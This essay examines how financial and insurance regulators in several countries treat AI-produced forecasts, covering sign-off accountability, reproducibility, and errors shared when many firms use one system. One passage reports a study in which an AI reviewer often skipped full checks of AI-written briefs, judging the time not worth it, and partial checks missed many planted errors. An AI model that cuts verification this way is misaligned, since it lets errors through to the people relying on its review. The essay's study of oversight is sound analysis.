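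The OCC said in April 2026 that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They hadn't issued it by mid-June, according to DefenseStorm, a company that sells security services to banks. On July 9, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned. Such a request only collects comments, so any new guidance would take longer.

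### Wider definitions in the UK and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. SS1/23, its statement on model risk for banks, defines a model more widely. The definition, as quoted by the Financial Reporting Council, allows a model's inputs to come from expert judgment and its output to be qualitative. A language model that reads the news and rates a borrower "high risk" could arguably qualify. SS1/23 has been in force since May 2024, but it applies only to banks and similar institutions that have permission to calculate their capital with their own models, and not to insurers.

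The *TAS 100* rules on models cover an AI system if a UK actuary uses it in technical work and it meets the Financial Reporting Council's definition of a model. The definition requires a specification of what the model should represent, its inputs and the relationships between them. A neural network that projects death rates fits well, but a general language model fits less well because its developers never specified which parts of the economy it should represent. An actuary could therefore argue that a language-model forecaster isn't a model, but the separate rules on assumptions and judgment would still require the actuary to justify using the forecast.

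Canada's regulator, OSFI, avoids this doubt in Guideline E-23 by including AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The guideline covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and takes effect on May 1, 2027. Four months before then, Canadian insurers will stop needing a peer review of their actuary's work.

### Insurance rules that depend on the decision

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems by their use. High-risk uses include judging an individual's creditworthiness and assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Systems for these uses must have technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight, among other things. The Act originally required compliance by August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2, 2027, at the latest.

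A neural network that sets the premium for one person's life insurance is therefore high-risk, but one that estimates the reserve for the whole block of policies is not on the list. The Act's preamble also exempts AI that calculates insurers' capital requirements under EU law. This makes sense if the aim is to protect individuals from unfair treatment, though an inadequate reserve can hurt every policyholder at once.

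In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national supervisors, published an opinion explaining how existing insurance law applies to AI that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The opinion added no new duties. EIOPA expects insurers to keep records, explain results in a way that suits the audience and arrange human oversight, all in proportion to the risk. Insurers also remain responsible for AI systems they buy.

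In the US, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have issued it. An insurer in those states needs a written program for managing its AI systems, including those from vendors. The main concern is harm to consumers, such as an unfair premium or a wrongly refused claim. The NAIC has also developed an evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires examiners can use to learn how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that AI and which data its riskiest systems rely on. About a dozen states signed up to pilot it in 2026.

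Some of an insurer's internal forecasts may not be covered by any of these rules. Suppose its investment team asks a language model for the chance that interest rates will exceed 6% within three years. The answer doesn't decide anything about an individual customer, so the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply and the NAIC's main concern doesn't arise. If the team members aren't actuaries, actuarial standards don't bind them either. Those standards cover the forecast only when an actuary uses it, for example to set the 5% interest rate in the reserve.

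| Rules | Intended for | Learned predictor | Language-model forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve guidance (2026) | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Covered | Not covered |
| SS1/23 | UK banks that use their own models to calculate capital | Covered | Arguably covered |
| Guideline E-23 (from May 2027) | Federally regulated banks and insurers in Canada | Covered | Covered |
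| *TAS 100* | Technical actuarial work in the UK | Covered | Covered if it fits the definition of a model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Only for listed uses | Only for listed uses |
| NAIC bulletin | Insurers in states that have issued it | Covered | Covered |

### Forecasts made outside finance

Most other fields have no comparable rule requiring anyone to validate a forecast. Actuarial standards apply to actuaries in any industry, but most forecasters aren't actuaries.

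Some governments have rules for their own analysis. In 2012 the UK government cancelled a competition for a major rail franchise because of mistakes in its own calculations. A review then recommended that every model important to government business have a single senior owner. The Treasury's *Aqua Book* (2015) divides responsibility among a commissioner who asks for the analysis, an analyst who does it and an assurer who confirms that the checks were adequate. In a 2025 memorandum, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test and monitor AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety.

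*Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, recommends that developers and public bodies record who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinize it and what triggers action. It adds that one public body may be both developer and user. Such a body would need to bring in someone from outside for independent scrutiny.

Where no specific rule applies, general law does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A case over a forecast is harder to win because a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong, so the person who relied on it would usually have to show that someone made it carelessly. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found US lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% between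 2021 and 2025. That figure covers disputes of every kind, so it doesn't show that cases about forecasts are increasing.

### What a signature commits someone to

An actuary who signs off on a reserve takes professional responsibility for the methods and assumptions behind it. In the US, the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline can recommend that a professional body reprimand, suspend or expel the actuary. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council has its own enforcement arrangements for actuaries. Discipline depends on how the actuary worked, not on whether the estimate was right, since accuracy also depends on luck.

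UK law also makes executives personally liable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager of a financial company has written responsibilities. Regulators can fine or ban a manager if the company breaks a rule in the manager's area and they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An insurer's chief actuary normally falls under this regime. Under SS1/23, a bank should make one senior manager responsible for managing its model risk.

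The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says it is hard to know what counts as reasonable steps with AI, because the guidance is generic and regulators decided most past cases before AI was in wide use. The firm looks instead to cases about IT systems, such as that of TSB, a UK bank that moved its customers to a new IT platform in 2018 and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 because he hadn't made sure that TSB obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's word that its forecasts are well calibrated, without asking for evidence, could be in a similar position.

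UK regulators don't plan to write AI-specific rules for finance because they think existing rules already apply. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized this "wait-and-see" approach, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how companies treat customers, to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on accountability.

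In October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle says the examples do little to clarify what regulators expect. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November, with expectations for technology providers as well as financial companies. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's main reminder that companies using AI agents, and their senior managers, keep their regulatory obligations. Managers therefore know they will have to answer for an agent's work, but it is less clear how much checking would protect them.

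### Relying on a vendor's or an AI's work

Under the Financial Reporting Council's guidance, an actuary's duties depend on whether the actuary uses a model or only its output. An actuary who runs a vendor's model must understand it and make sure it is fit for purpose. An actuary who uses a figure from someone else's model as an assumption only has to make sure the figure is appropriate. That other person is responsible for the model, if producing the figure was technical actuarial work.

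This division works well between two actuaries, but with AI it can leave nobody required to understand the system that produced a number. Suppose a marketing analyst asks a language model for a lapse rate and passes the answer, 4%, to the actuary. The actuary must check that 4% is appropriate, but doesn't have to understand the language model. If the analyst's work isn't technical actuarial work, the analyst doesn't have to understand it either. If the actuary had asked the language model directly, the actuary would have had to understand it, assuming it counts as a model under the rules.

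The NAIC's model rules for US life insurers raise a similar difficulty. An actuary who certifies reserves and relies on another expert's analysis must attach a signed statement from that expert. An AI system can't sign a statement, and a vendor's employee who signed instead may know little more than the actuary about why the system used 4%.

A signature also means less if nobody can reproduce the result. The reserve formula gives $16.7 million every time someone enters 4% and 5%, but an agent asked to estimate the reserve from scratch might choose a lapse rate of 4% one day and 3% the next, which would raise the reserve to $20.5 million. On December 1, 2026, the Society of Actuaries (2026) and MIT FutureTech released the first report of their Foresight Project, on AI and the future of the profession. *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) says the report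 found governance frameworks under strain because they were designed for deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same inputs. The research is exploratory, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. *AI risk report warns financial services against tick-box governance* (Martin, 2026) describes a report by Australia's Actuaries Institute and the University of Technology Sydney that also found AI governance lagging in finance.

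### Whether people who approve AI output check it

Most of these rules rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. The evidence that people do so reliably is not encouraging.

In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small, and a doctor reading a short case has less time than an actuary reviewing a reserve. But the doctors were experts working in their own field, and all of them had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

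Looking for more evidence doesn't necessarily help people judge an AI system's answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. In one, they became more confident in its answers after looking for evidence online, even when the answers were wrong.

Skipping a check can also be a rational choice. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checked AI-written briefs about companies' accounts. The reviewer's instructions put the cost of looking up one figure at 3 minutes and the cost of missing an error at 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A full check needed nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above

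27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%.

When the stated error rate was 5%, the reviewer checked every line in 54% of cases. Skipping the check was not a serious misjudgment, because a full check would take 27 minutes and no check would take an expected 30. Partial checks were much less effective than full ones. On drafts with a planted error, one lookup caught 32% of the errors, three caught 48%, and nine caught all of them.

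The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but the same calculation applies to them. If only 1% of drafts contain an error, skipping the check loses an expected 6 minutes, and a reviewer who considers only time will stop checking. As the AI becomes more reliable, its remaining errors therefore become more likely to get past the reviewer.

Reviewers may also not bear the cost of what they miss. Suppose a full review of the reserve costs $5,000 and would reveal the missing link between lapses and interest rates, worth 1.4 million dollars. The review is then worthwhile for the insurer if the chance of such a flaw is above

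5,000 ÷ 1,400,000 ≈ 0.36%

or about 1 in 280. The reviewer, who has a deadline and nine other spreadsheets to approve, may weigh it differently.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues for human oversight in AI-assisted social science. Three expert reviewers, who didn't know how each system had been set up, graded the output of 280 runs. If the human in charge found a design flaw and refused to approve publication, the researchers counted the run as a success because the flawed claim went no further. This is a reasonable measure of safety, but someone who found fault with everything would also let no flawed claims through. A company that measures its approvers this way therefore also needs to know how much sound work they reject.

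### Making approval more than a signature

Tom Durkin, an actuary at the consulting firm LCP, doubts that having a "human in the loop" is enough. In *A human in the loop*, he attributes the problem mainly to workload, because AI can build in minutes a model that takes days to review properly. If a review takes two days, a team of six can review three new models a day, while one AI agent could produce dozens. He proposes having AI build reusable components that people review thoroughly once, so that later reviews can focus on how the components have been applied or changed.

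Durkin also suggests checking whether reviewers spot known errors in test cases. This would replace an assurance that somebody reviewed the work with an estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch, though an imprecise one. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. Planted errors also tend to be definite mistakes, such as a wrong formula, so a reviewer could find all 20 and still not ask whether lapses depend on interest rates.

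Another remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. An actuary could write down a lapse rate, then look at the agent's 4% and explain any difference. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that forcing people to think reduces their overreliance on AI, but that they prefer easier interfaces. A company that chooses its software by staff satisfaction could therefore end up with worse oversight.

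Human review also depends on which results the reviewer sees. *Beyond accuracy* points out that competent reviewers can't catch errors in output that never reaches them. For example, if an insurer sent an actuary only the forecasts in which the AI had low confidence, the actuary would never see a forecast that was confident and wrong.

### The argument that human judgment is opaque too

Some people think the whole search for hidden assumptions in AI applies a double standard. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision makers. Applied to forecasts, the argument runs roughly as follows:

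1. Rules for estimates should depend on what makes an estimate risky, not on whether a person or a machine produced it.
2. What makes AI estimates risky is that nobody can see which judgments produced them.
3. Nobody can see this in human experts either, because their stated reasons often aren't what moved them.
4. Institutions manage the risk from human experts adequately with disclosure, testing, review and validation.
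5. AI estimates therefore need no stricter rules than human ones.

There is good evidence that people misreport their reasons. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect. Planted cues in tests of language models work in much the same way.

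The fourth premise is weaker, because the long-term care insurers' lapse rates and the German banks' default estimates both went through approved procedures and were still badly wrong. Someone could accept that humans and AI deserve equal treatment and conclude that the rules for both should be stricter.

The second premise is the most doubtful because opacity isn't the only risk. The premise leaves out what happens to the person or system responsible for a bad estimate, and how many institutions use the same source.

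At a seminar in Toronto in December 2025, three actuaries proposed that companies govern generative AI like a new employee (Society of Actuaries Research Institute, 2026). A company would set hiring criteria, supervise the system and keep monitoring its work, because conventional model management suits tools that don't change. The comparison is useful for deciding how much to delegate, but it is weakest on accountability.

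### Questioning, punishing and rerunning

An actuary whose judgment is opaque can still be called to explain it, and may lose the right to practice if the explanation shows carelessness, which gives them a reason to check the work beforehand. *Actuarial Mindsets for Leading in the AI Era* (Poon Affat, 2026) describes an expert panel that considered one actuary's ability to question and understand another's analysis essential to accountability. An AI system will also answer questions about its analysis, but it has no professional license that could be revoked for carelessness.

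Defenders of equal treatment can reply that the person who signs the AI's estimate does have one. This reply is persuasive if the signer can find the AI's mistakes. If not, the signature mainly determines who takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

A better reply is that AI can be examined in ways that people can't. An insurer could have an agent build the reserve model 1,000 times and find, say, that it links policy lapses to interest rates in 300 of them. This would show that the link is a choice that could have gone either way. An actuary asked to set the same assumption 1,000 times would remember the previous answers.

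This advantage exists only if someone keeps the right records. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) proposes that a system deciding on insurance applications should save the data it used, the guidebook passages it retrieved, its output, its reason for passing a case to a person, and any decision by that person to override it. Such a log records only a single run, so the insurer also needs the same version of the AI to find out what else could have happened.

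Users of commercial systems usually can't store the model, and vendors withdraw old versions. If lapses turn out to be far below 4% in year 12 of the reserve, the system that produced the 4% rate may have been withdrawn ten years earlier. An actuary who chose the rate might have retired by then, but a successor could often still ask them about it. An insurer can avoid the problem by using a model whose weights it can download and keep, or by requiring access to old versions in its contract with the vendor.

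### One system in many companies

Rerunning an AI system doesn't help with errors it makes every time, and these errors matter more when many companies use the same system. Suppose each of 100 insurers has a 5% chance of setting its reserves dangerously low. On average, five will do so, whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, the chance that 20 or more insurers will do so at once is about one in ten million. If all 100 rely on one AI system and share its errors, there is a 5% chance that all of them will do so at once.

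No single insurer is worse off in the second case, so its own validators would have no reason to object. But when an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state typically help pay its claims, and they could cope with five failures but not a hundred.

Human experts also share errors, so the difference is one of degree. Its size depends on how many insurers choose the same few AI systems and how much those systems' errors overlap.

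Existing rules mostly address errors shared by models within one institution. The Federal Reserve tells banks to consider their total risk from models that use common assumptions, data or methods, and the Financial Reporting Council gives actuaries a similar warning about shared inputs and code. A bank can follow this advice for its own models but can't see what other banks use. The FCA has identified a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). UK and EU rules on critical technology suppliers also cover risks across companies, but their main purpose is to keep services running during failures and cyberattacks. An AI system could run without interruption for years and still give every insurer the same wrong lapse rate.

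Supervisors are better placed to notice this than any single company, because they can question all the companies. They could compare the lapse rates that different insurers assume for similar policies, as researchers did with German banks' default estimates for the same borrower. They would also need to know which AI system and version each insurer used. Otherwise, they could be reassured by close agreement that arose only because the insurers used the same system.
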